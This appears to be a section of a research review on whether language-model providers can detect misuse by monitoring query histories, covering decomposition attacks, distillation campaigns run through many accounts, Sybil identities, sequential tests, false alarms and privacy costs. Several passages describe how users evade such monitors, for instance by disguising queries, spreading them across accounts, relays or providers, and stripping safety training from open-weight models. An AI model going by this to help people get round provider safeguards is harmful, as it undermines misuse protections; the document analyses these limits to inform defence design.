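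Similar reasoning applies to filters that read prompts and answers. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no external filter much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

### How much of this applies to language models

A language model meets several of the conditions. It accepts almost any text and answers many questions, and the provider can't see what the user calculates on their own computer. Monitors have limited computing power, as the theorems assume. Covert learning also works on functions that don't follow any neat rule, so a model's irregular behavior doesn't rule it out.

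A provider could also remove other conditions that the theorems depend on. The theorems use random inputs, which would stand out in a record of ordinary conversations. A provider can refuse to process them, though this would cause programmers and testers some inconvenience. Hiding a question from an oracle also requires exact answers to unusual queries, which language models often get wrong. If a user needed 100 correct answers, and each had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the user would succeed in about one attempt in 170.

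Nobody has established the most important condition, which is that ordinary sentences can replace random inputs. To learn covertly in natural language, a user would need requests that look like other people's but still serve a hidden purpose, and a simulator with access only to ordinary conversations would have to be able to imitate the user's log. The theorems also assume a defined function f. Such a function is easy to define for the bonus rules, but nobody has written down one whose values are "what this paragraph of chemistry lets a reader do". The results therefore give reason to doubt any claim that a monitor can provably infer a user's aim, but they don't show that users of today's models can conceal their aims.

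Some experimental evidence suggests that users who hide their purpose learn less from their queries. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated campaigns to copy a model's mathematical ability and trained a small model on what each campaign would have collected. With 3,000 queries, an undisguised campaign raised the small model's score on school mathematics by 10.4 points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points. Khilar also had a language model rewrite useful questions in the style of real users, but a classifier could distinguish them from real users' questions almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98).

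How much disguising a campaign reduced the small model's gains depended on what the model lacked. A different model that already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format gained as much from disguised campaigns as from open ones. The main comparison used one small student model, one benchmark and two runs. The language model that rewrote the questions was also small, and a better one might produce more convincing questions.

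Khilar also proves a limit that needs no cryptography. Suppose harmless groups of users that behave exactly like the campaign appear in a share π of weeks, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of weeks without a campaign. Then

the probability of detecting the campaign in a given week ≤ α/π.

If α is 1% and π is 20%, no monitor that reads only queries can detect the campaign more than 5% of the time. This holds only if the behaviour matches exactly, which is a strong assumption for most campaigns.

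Relays, services that pass on their own customers' requests, may come close to meeting it. Khilar cites an Anthropic report about one that sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. These requests show what the customers wanted, and the provider may read every one correctly without learning that the relay's operator is keeping the answers to train a model. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and one that mixes many people's conversations in a single account might still look unusual.

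### One person with many accounts

Even if each request were perfectly clear, the provider would need to know which ones came from the same user. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied computer networks that must determine whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties. He concluded that, without a trusted authority to certify identities, one party can always appear as many except under unrealistic conditions.

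One way to test whether two identities belong to different parties is to have both solve puzzles at the same time, which a single party might not be able to do. But he proves that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass as ρ members. If the tests take place at different times, it can pass as any number of members by reusing the same resources. Asking established members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because if a newcomer needs q vouchers, a group that controls q accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.

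Payment checks have the same weakness. If a provider requires a refundable deposit of 20 per account, someone with 2,000 can hold a hundred accounts at a time, and can open any number in turn if the provider returns each deposit before the next is due. A nonrefundable fee would stop this reuse, but every honest customer would also have to pay it.

Douceur's theorem shows that having accounts is no substitute for certification. It doesn't rule out a model provider identifying its users, because a provider, unlike the networks he studied, can act as the central authority or rely on one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks entirely, but that Douceur gives no method for ensuring one identity per person. In practice, somebody has to check this manually or in person, and the authority must also find and revoke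 lost or stolen identities. Even perfect certification wouldn't reveal that two colleagues were sharing their answers.

For a leakage budget, the consequence is simple. If each account may leak at most B and a user has n accounts that the provider can't link, the limit on his total is

B + B + … + B = nB,

provided the answers are independent once the secret is fixed.

A provider could reduce B to compensate. To keep the total below 0.5 nats for someone with 24,000 accounts, the number in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, it would have to limit each account to about 0.00002 nats. An honest user with one account would get almost no information on any subject the budget covered. A budget shared by all users, as in differential privacy, does not grow with the number of accounts, but it runs out sooner.

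Using several providers has the same effect as using several accounts. If five companies offer models that know the same facts, and a user has ten accounts with each company and a limit of 0.1 nats per account, his combined limit is 5 nats even if every company keeps to its budget. This matters for general knowledge, which models from different companies mostly share, but not for Ana's salary, which only her employer's assistant can access.

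Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, produce no query history for a provider to read. Brown and colleagues point out that users can also remove these models' safety training with modest effort. They expect attackers to combine such a model with a stronger commercial one, which may have more knowledge, higher speed or better tools. A provider can still limit what its own answers add to an open-weight model, but its collection of priors must cover users who already have such a model, and it must recalculate as better open models appear.

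### Linking accounts by what they ask

Many monitors assume that each user ID represents a different person. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) collects signs of growing capability across a user's conversations, so it can track someone who starts a new conversation each day. However, it groups the evidence by user ID, so the evidence about someone with two IDs is split between two records. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that, for each new request, retrieves related information from other users' conversations and determines in real time whether they are part of one project. TwinGate also searches across all users' requests. These monitors find related content, which is evidence that accounts belong together but isn't proof.

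Khilar used public records of real conversations, treating each scrambled internet address as an account. Khilar added fifty accounts that worked together and tested whether a monitor could find them from their queries alone. To avoid tuning the monitors to the test, Khilar fixed their design first and then ran them once on 17 later weeks of data.

Three versions of the monitor caught undisguised campaigns in 86% to 100% of those weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that examined one account at a time had caught almost none. When the campaigns included ordinary requests as cover, two versions caught nothing, while the best caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the setup.

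The test was much easier than a provider's task, because colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts monitored. For a provider with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluding accounts would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no monitor that both kept false alarms low and caught campaigns reliably. All the monitors compare current traffic with past traffic, so they are less effective when the past data already includes the campaign.

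The monitors didn't detect extraction itself, either. In the earlier tests, a harmless team used several accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics questions, and it set off one monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as a copying campaign did. Khilar therefore recommends treating an alarm as a reason for a person to investigate, not as proof of extraction.

Query monitoring worked better when the provider could already link some accounts through other evidence, such as payment details. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of all its accounts, though this assumed a known campaign size and an ideally chosen threshold. Monitors that used queries alone found only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, although nearly all the accounts they flagged were colluders. At that rate, someone with a hundred accounts would still have about 70 to 90 separate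 budgets.

Even a small difference between a campaign and ordinary traffic can lead to detection eventually. If D measures how far a typical week with the campaign differs from a week without it, in nats, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α)/D weeks.

With α at 1%, that is about nine weeks if D is 0.5 and 92 weeks if D is 0.05. If the monitor knows which accounts to watch, Khilar calculates that a campaign of 1,640 queries a week can hide only about 51 useful queries over twelve weeks, beyond the roughly 290 that ordinary users would have sent anyway. This limit seriously restricts someone copying a model, but not someone who needs only two payroll totals.

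### Identity checks, retention and shared records

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor depends on a stable identifier and that a determined user could change accounts. But they argue that each new account takes effort and may need a new payment method, and that opening many accounts can itself look suspicious. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and a provider might build on those checks. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers consider stronger identity or payment verification, but leave its design to others.

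*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives a less favorable assessment of a similar proposal for cloud companies, which rent out computing power, citing an objection that identity checks there would conflict with privacy rules. The loss of privacy is also greater with language models than with most services, because people ask them about illnesses, debts and divorces. Once a provider has verified a user's name, its log links those questions to a known person, and a thief or a court order can expose it.

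Retention limits reduce that risk but also shorten the history. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 days, and a manager asks for the full payroll total in March and the total without Ana in May, the provider never has both queries on record at once. European data protection law lets companies keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires. A provider can argue that it needs years of history to catch the few people who spread related queries over months, but keeping everyone's history that long would mean storing the private questions of many other users.

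*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes a compromise in which an automated system keeps and inspects logs only if a highly precise test indicates a particular kind of misuse. This protects most users, but it fails against decomposition. The request for 612,000 does not trigger the test, so the system discards it, and the monitor has nothing to subtract 548,000 from when the second request arrives. The paper also expresses doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable, even with such techniques.

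A provider could keep a summary of each account and delete the text. A running total is enough for a privacy budget, and the provider can store the score of a test that gathers evidence week by week. But a summary records only what its designer thought relevant. If the provider later realises that two kinds of answer are dangerous together, it can't look up who received both.

Beaver and Feigenbaum's theorem depends on the oracles not comparing logs, so providers could address this gap by sharing records. Nearly all of them would have to take part, because Holmgren and Jawale's result limits what servers can learn even if all but one of them cooperate, and there are no logs to share from open-weight models. A shared database of full conversations would also seriously threaten privacy, because it would show each company what people had asked its competitors. Providers could instead exchange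 lists of banned accounts, which would help against repeat offenders but not against a user whose individual requests never gave anyone a reason to ban him.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

No theorem about natural language yet settles whether query histories are informative. A proof that users can conceal their aims would have to show that, given a realistic collection of ordinary requests and a defined secret such as the bonus rules, somebody can learn the secret from a real model without any efficient monitor being able to distinguish his requests from the rest. A refutation would have to show that, for some class of secrets, anyone who learns more than a stated amount must leave a log that an efficient test can recognise. Either result would probably cover a narrow subject at first. Until one exists, supporters of trained monitors can cite the difficulty of concealment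 in Khilar's experiments, though critics can reply that this doesn't guarantee concealment will remain difficult.

Experiments could replace much of the argument about completeness. A provider could pay volunteers to open known numbers of accounts, carry out harmless projects over several months and share answers in some cases but not in others. It could then measure how many accounts it linked correctly and how many strangers it linked by mistake. The rate of false links would have to be extremely low. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so wrongly linking even one pair in a million would create 500,000 false links. Khilar also proposes using real provider logs to measure how strongly ordinary users already resemble coordinated groups. This resemblance roughly doubled between two periods of the public data, so a provider would have to repeat the measurement regularly.

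Such experiments should report how many separate identities a person has left after linking, as well as the share of accounts linked. If a provider correctly linked 99% of one person's 24,000 accounts into one group, the remaining 240 would still have separate budgets, which at 0.1 nats each would total 24 nats.

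## What does protection cost ordinary users?

A provider that can't tell who holds an account can still limit leakage by answering less. Approved templates, shared privacy budgets and auditors that refuse when in doubt all provide guarantees this way. Honest users bear most of the burden, through answers they don't get and false alarms. The four views differ on whether that burden is acceptable.

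### Withholding answers at random

The 2024 preprint of *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* describes a defence whose price is easy to calculate. Glukhov and colleagues adapted it from the survey method of randomised response. Their assistant returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. Chance alone decides which, so an empty reply reveals nothing. If L is the most that any single query can leak on average, for any prior the provider guards against, the assistant keeps every query within ε by setting

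t = ε/L, or t = 1 if L is below ε.

If the worst query leaks 0.5 nats and ε is 0.01, then t is 0.02 and the assistant withholds 98% of its answers. Glukhov and colleagues prove that an honest user's expected benefit falls by the same proportion, assuming empty replies are worth nothing to them.

A user who is refused can ask again and expect one answer in 50 attempts, but so can an adversary. If the provider therefore sets a total leakage budget B for each user and divides it equally among k queries, it answers each query with probability t = B/(kL), where L is the leakage per answer. The expected number of answers is then kt = B/L. With B and L both at 0.5 nats, each user gets one answer on average, whether the provider allows 50 queries or 50,000.

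Ordinary users lose this many answers partly because the question that could leak the most sets t for every question, so the assistant withholds the holiday calendar as often as Ana's pay. A provider could keep the guarantee and choose a separate t for each question, based on how much its answer might leak. The assistant would then always answer calendar questions. But the provider would need a reliable upper limit on how much the answer to each question could leak, and nobody has that for a general language model.

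### A cap on what honest users can learn

The ICLR version of the paper gives a limit that applies to any mechanism that keeps each query within ε. Let U be the answer to an honest user's question, A the answer to a forbidden question and Y the assistant's reply. In simplified notation, Glukhov and colleagues prove that

I(U; Y) ≤ ε + min [H(U|A) + I_perm(A; Y)].

The left side is the mutual information between U and Y, which is how much the honest user learns. H(U|A) is how uncertain the user would still be about his own question if he knew the forbidden answer. I_perm is the part of the reply's information about A that concerns permitted answers. The minimum is taken over every forbidden question and every prior in the provider's collection, so one forbidden question close to the honest user's is enough to lower the cap.

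The proof splits what the reply reveals about U into two amounts. The first is at most what the reply reveals about A, which is ε plus the permitted part. The second is what the reply adds for someone who already knows A, which can't exceed H(U|A).

The cap is exact when the confidential information determines the answer to the user's legitimate question. Suppose a pensions clerk needs to know whether Ana earns more than 61,200, and all four of her possible salaries are confidential. Her salary determines the answer, so H(U|A) is zero and the clerk can learn at most ε. A truthful reply would give him 0.69 nats of information but leak the same amount about her salary. No mechanism can tell him more about the answer than it reveals about her salary.

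The finance office, which wants the total for Ana's department, is much better off. In the earlier example, the other nine people's combined pay has 100 equally likely values. Someone who knew Ana's salary would still have 4.61 nats of uncertainty about the total, so the cap barely restricts an office that has 4.62 nats to learn. Randomised response would still serve the office badly, because the total leaks 0.018 nats about Ana and, with ε at 0.01, the assistant would withhold it 45% of the time.

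A better mechanism in this case would withhold only the totals that reveal something about Ana's salary, which are the three lowest and three highest of the 103 possible. The assistant would then refuse 3% of the time. A refusal is equally likely under each of her four possible salaries, so refusing would leak nothing. The office would learn 4.57 nats on average, close to the cap. This mechanism works for one query and one assumed prior, but it shows that randomised response can deprive honest users of far more information than the theorem requires.

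The term for permitted answers offers limited relief. Suppose that only salaries above 60,000 are confidential, and the assistant gives Ana's pay if it is lower and refuses otherwise. A refusal then reveals that she earns either 64,000 or 70,000, and the expected leakage is 0.35 nats. Glukhov and colleagues concede that favouring permitted conclusions may be hard, depending on the priors.

Knowledge with both good and bad uses probably falls between the clerk's case and the finance office's. The cap can be very loose there, because it assumes that a reply could, with no extra leakage, convey everything in U that A doesn't determine. The sentences that explain a hazard to a safety officer may also explain it to everyone else, and the theorem doesn't establish how much a provider could cut before the officer lost what he needed.

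### When most alarms are false

A trained monitor withholds nothing from users it never flags, which is its main attraction. But suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and its monitor detects 95% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. The monitor will flag 95 malicious accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts are malicious.

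*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about tools for predicting violence, gives the general rule. If a share π of cases are true ones, at least half the flags are right only if

detection rate / false-positive rate ≥ (1 − π)/π.

At a base rate of 1%, the ratio must be at least 99. In the example, it must be at least 99,999, but the monitor's ratio is 950. To reach the target without catching fewer malicious accounts, the monitor could flag only about one in 105,000 honest accounts.

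Benchmarks tend to understate this problem because attacks make up a much larger share of them than of real traffic. Pramod and colleagues tolerate false alarms on almost one in ten harmless transcripts, which would mean nearly a million false alarms for every ten million. Even when attacks are fairly common, most alerts can be false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with a respectable AUC of 0.879. When 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

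That detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs, but 38.7% of the harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. A monitor of query histories will probably have the same bias. At the payroll company, it would mostly flag auditors, who routinely compare overlapping totals, and an average false-positive rate would understate how often it flagged them.

Heavy users are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless queries at random, someone who sends a thousand of them has a 63% chance of at least one flag. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which describes a defence against model extraction, therefore measures false alarms over whole sessions. In 500 simulated harmless sessions of 50 queries each, the defence triggered in 4.2% of sessions at one threshold and 1.3% at a stricter one.

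### What a long history adds

A monitor with memory can wait for more evidence before it accuses anyone. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this efficiently. After each query x, the monitor adds

ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)]

to the account's score, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that a malicious and an honest user would send that query. It raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(1/α).

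This limits an honest user's chance of ever causing an alarm to α, however long they use the service. The ratio of the two probabilities, multiplied over an honest user's queries, behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever holding a million. A malicious user's score rises by D per query on average, so the expected number of queries before an alarm is roughly ln(1/α)/D, the formula that Khilar used for weeks of traffic.

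With α at one in a million, the monitor needs about 1,400 queries to flag a malicious user if D is 0.01, and about 140 if D is 0.1. Ten million honest accounts would then produce about ten false alarms over their lifetimes instead of 10,000. The monitor would eventually catch every malicious user who kept querying.

If 20% of an honest manager's questions are about group totals, compared with 30% of a snooper's, D is 0.028 and an alarm takes about 490 queries. If the snooper's share were 22%, D would be 0.0012 and an alarm would take more than 11,000 queries. A snooper whose queries are similar enough to an honest user's can finish long before the monitor has enough evidence.

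Users with short projects can finish before the alarm triggers, without disguising their queries. Two queries would trigger an alarm at this α only if a snooper were about a thousand times more likely than an honest manager to make each one, and the ratio for requests for departmental totals is far lower.

By the same formula, if each answer leaks ℓ nats and the leaks add up, a user learns about ℓ ln(1/α)/D nats before a sequential test raises the alarm. Keeping that below 0.5 nats with α at one in a million would require every query to supply about 28 times as many nats of evidence about the user as its answer leaks, which nobody has shown for language-model queries.

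Wald's calculation assumes that the monitor knows both distributions and that queries are independent. If the distribution for honest users is wrong, the monitor raises false alarms, whereas an error in the one for malicious users only delays detection. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) addresses this by requiring the false-alarm limit α to hold for every model of normal behaviour in a stated set. An honest auditor is better protected if the set includes a model that fits how he works, but a wider set usually makes malicious users harder to detect.

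Real queries aren't independent. A manager preparing a budget asks for one total after another, and a monitor that treats each query as new evidence will count the same task many times. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes watching for changes in how each interaction depends on earlier ones. This removes the double counting but requires a model of how honest users' questions follow from each other.

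Honest queries lower the score, so a long honest record also delays detection if the user later starts snooping. In the payroll example, a manager who turned to snooping after a thousand honest queries would make about 1,400 snooping queries before triggering an alarm, instead of 490. A method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) prevents this extra delay by never letting the score fall below zero, but it loses the lifetime guarantee. At the same threshold, it could raise a false alarm about once in every million honest queries, so ten million accounts with a thousand honest queries each could produce about 10,000 false alarms.

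*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM to the turns of a single conversation with a language model. Its detector, which also simulates how the conversation might continue, warned a little over one turn before the model complied with a harmful request. It wrongly flagged between 6.6% and 8.0% of harmless conversations. The study didn't follow users across conversations or accounts.

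Adding up evidence doesn't always beat simpler methods. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared sequential tests with a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety score crosses a fixed threshold. The simple monitor was competitive and gave earlier alarms, though a sequential test caught more of the harmful multi-turn conversations. None of the monitors caught as many as 80% of those conversations, because their shared scores were too weak. Memory can also make a monitor less accurate. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a sequential monitor had a higher AUC than the baseline on decomposition with all six models, but a lower AUC on prompt injection. With one model, the prompt-injection AUC was 0.921 for the baseline and 0.521 for the sequential monitor.

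### A proved trade-off for image classifiers

History-based defences were used for image classifiers before they were used for language models. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture usually sends it many slightly altered copies to see how the output changes. The defence stores past queries, converts each image into a list of features, and flags a new image if its features are within a distance τ of those of a stored image. A larger τ catches more altered copies but also flags more images from honest users that happen to resemble stored ones.

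Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on how well this can work. Let δ be the random noise that the attacker adds, M the average distance between two honest images, and α_fp the probability that the defence confuses two honest images. K_U and K_L are the most and the least that the conversion to features stretches distances. Then

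detection rate ≤ Pr[length of δ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α_fp)].

The bound is weak at the low false-alarm rates providers would want. Cutting α_fp from 1% to 0.1% changes the distance on the right-hand side by less than 1%. If the noise is small compared with the distance between honest images, the bound is close to 100%, so the theorem doesn't rule out near-perfect detection with very few false alarms. It mainly shows that an attacker whose queries are as varied as honest ones will escape detection.

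A companion theorem covers a simplified defence that rounds every feature to a whole number and flags exact matches. An altered copy escapes detection if at least one feature rounds differently, but the published formula uses the probability that all of them do. The theorem is still true, but its limit is much looser than necessary. With ten features, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the published upper limit on the detection rate is above 99.99%, while the corrected limit is about 3%.

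The experiments are more persuasive than either bound. Hooda and colleagues tested two defences, Blacklight and PIHA, on samples of up to a million images. At every threshold, more detection meant more false positives, and noisier copies made the trade-off worse. But they also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of how to change the image, so avoiding detection made the attack less effective. Khilar's copying campaigns were similarly less effective when disguised.

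Later work has tried to improve the trade-off by using more of the history. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries in pairs inevitably flags honest users who send similar images, and judges the whole sequence instead. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, point to frames from a security camera, which look alike but aren't an attack. An attacker chooses each image based on the classifier's last output, so Lee and colleagues added a check for that dependence. They report a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for earlier methods, and their method caught every attack sequence in the main test.

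None of these papers applies its results to language-model histories, and no published theorem seems to extend Hooda and colleagues' bound to them. The closest candidate for such an extension is TwinGate, which also blocks a request whose vector is too close to a stored one. But the pieces of a decomposed question aren't noisy copies of one text, so the bound's assumptions don't hold.

One lesson that does carry over is that a monitor with a longer memory needs a more exact test of similarity to keep false alarms equally rare. Hooda and colleagues' α_fp is the chance of confusing two particular queries, but a monitor compares each new request with everything it has stored. If the comparisons were independent, a monitor with six million stored requests could confuse only about three pairs in ten billion if it were to block no more than 0.2% of harmless requests.

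### What happens after an alarm

An alarm harms an honest user only through the provider's response. In the example with 10 million accounts, about 105 honest people are flagged for every malicious one. A response is therefore worthwhile only if the harm it prevents at a malicious account is more than about 105 times the harm it does to an honest person. A mild response can meet this condition even when a ban doesn't.

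| Response | What a wrongly flagged user loses | What it does to a real leak |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the query | One answer, or a whole task if the refusals continue | Stops it, if the refusal comes before the last piece |
| Slow the account down | Time | Very little if two answers are enough |
| Ask for identification | Some privacy, and access if he has no documents | Nothing directly, but it makes accounts easier to link |
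| Send to human review | Privacy, and more time if the provider freezes the account | Nothing until the reviewer decides |

Slowing an account down can make the monitor less effective. At 20 queries a day, 1,400 queries take 70 days. If the provider deletes records after 30 days, the monitor can account for at most 600 queries at a time, unless it keeps the running score.

A provider can also answer a suspicious query with an earlier result instead of refusing it. *AdvQDet* (2024), another defence for image classifiers, does this by returning a stored prediction. An honest user who sends a similar image probably still gets the right label, while an attacker learns nothing new. The payroll assistant couldn't do this when a manager asks for a new total, because it would have no earlier answer to return.

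Human review is the most accurate response but takes the most labor. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 10,095 flagged accounts would take about 2,500 hours, or 27 hours for each malicious account found. Reviewers would also read the conversations of 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

A stronger automatic check could run before reviewers read the accounts, an option Schirmer and colleagues suggest. If it confirmed 95% of the malicious accounts as malicious, along with 1% of the honest ones, reviewers would have about 90 malicious accounts and 100 honest ones to read. This works only if the check uses different evidence. An auditor who looks suspicious to one model because he compares totals will probably look suspicious to a better model for the same reason.

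### Measuring the price

A provider could settle much of this disagreement by measuring how many honest users' accounts its monitor flags in a year and what happens to them. It would need to report the rate separately for groups such as auditors and security engineers, and count the tasks people abandon as well as the appeals they win.

Measurements of how protection affects ordinary users have to come from real traffic. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes an early test set of 183 harmless conversations that a language model wrote about cooking, travel and similar subjects. They were easy to separate from attacks because they were short and their content was clean. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, found that their near-perfect detection of multi-turn attacks came largely from counting the turns. A smaller signal remained after they removed the turn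 count.

Establishing a very low false-positive rate also takes a lot of data. Under one calibration rule used by Schirmer and colleagues, a provider that wants to limit the rate to ε needs at least 1/ε − 1 examples known to be safe, even if the monitor flags none of them. For a limit of one in a million, that means about a million accounts confirmed to be honest.

The number of malicious accounts is even harder to measure. If one account in 100,000 is malicious, a thorough audit of 10,000 randomly chosen accounts has a 90% chance of finding none. Auditors can use test accounts to estimate what share of malicious accounts a monitor catches, but not how many exist. The chance that a flagged account is malicious depends on that number.

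For mechanisms that withhold information, the quantity to measure is H(U|A), the separation between honest and forbidden questions. In the restaurant sauce example, researchers could collect the questions diners actually ask and see how many someone with the secret recipe could answer. The recipe fully determines whether the sauce contains nuts, so a diner with an allergy can learn no more about nuts than the budget allows anyone to learn about the recipe. If most questions were like this one, a strict budget would make even the best-designed assistant useless to diners, but it would have almost no effect on them if most questions were about opening hours and prices.
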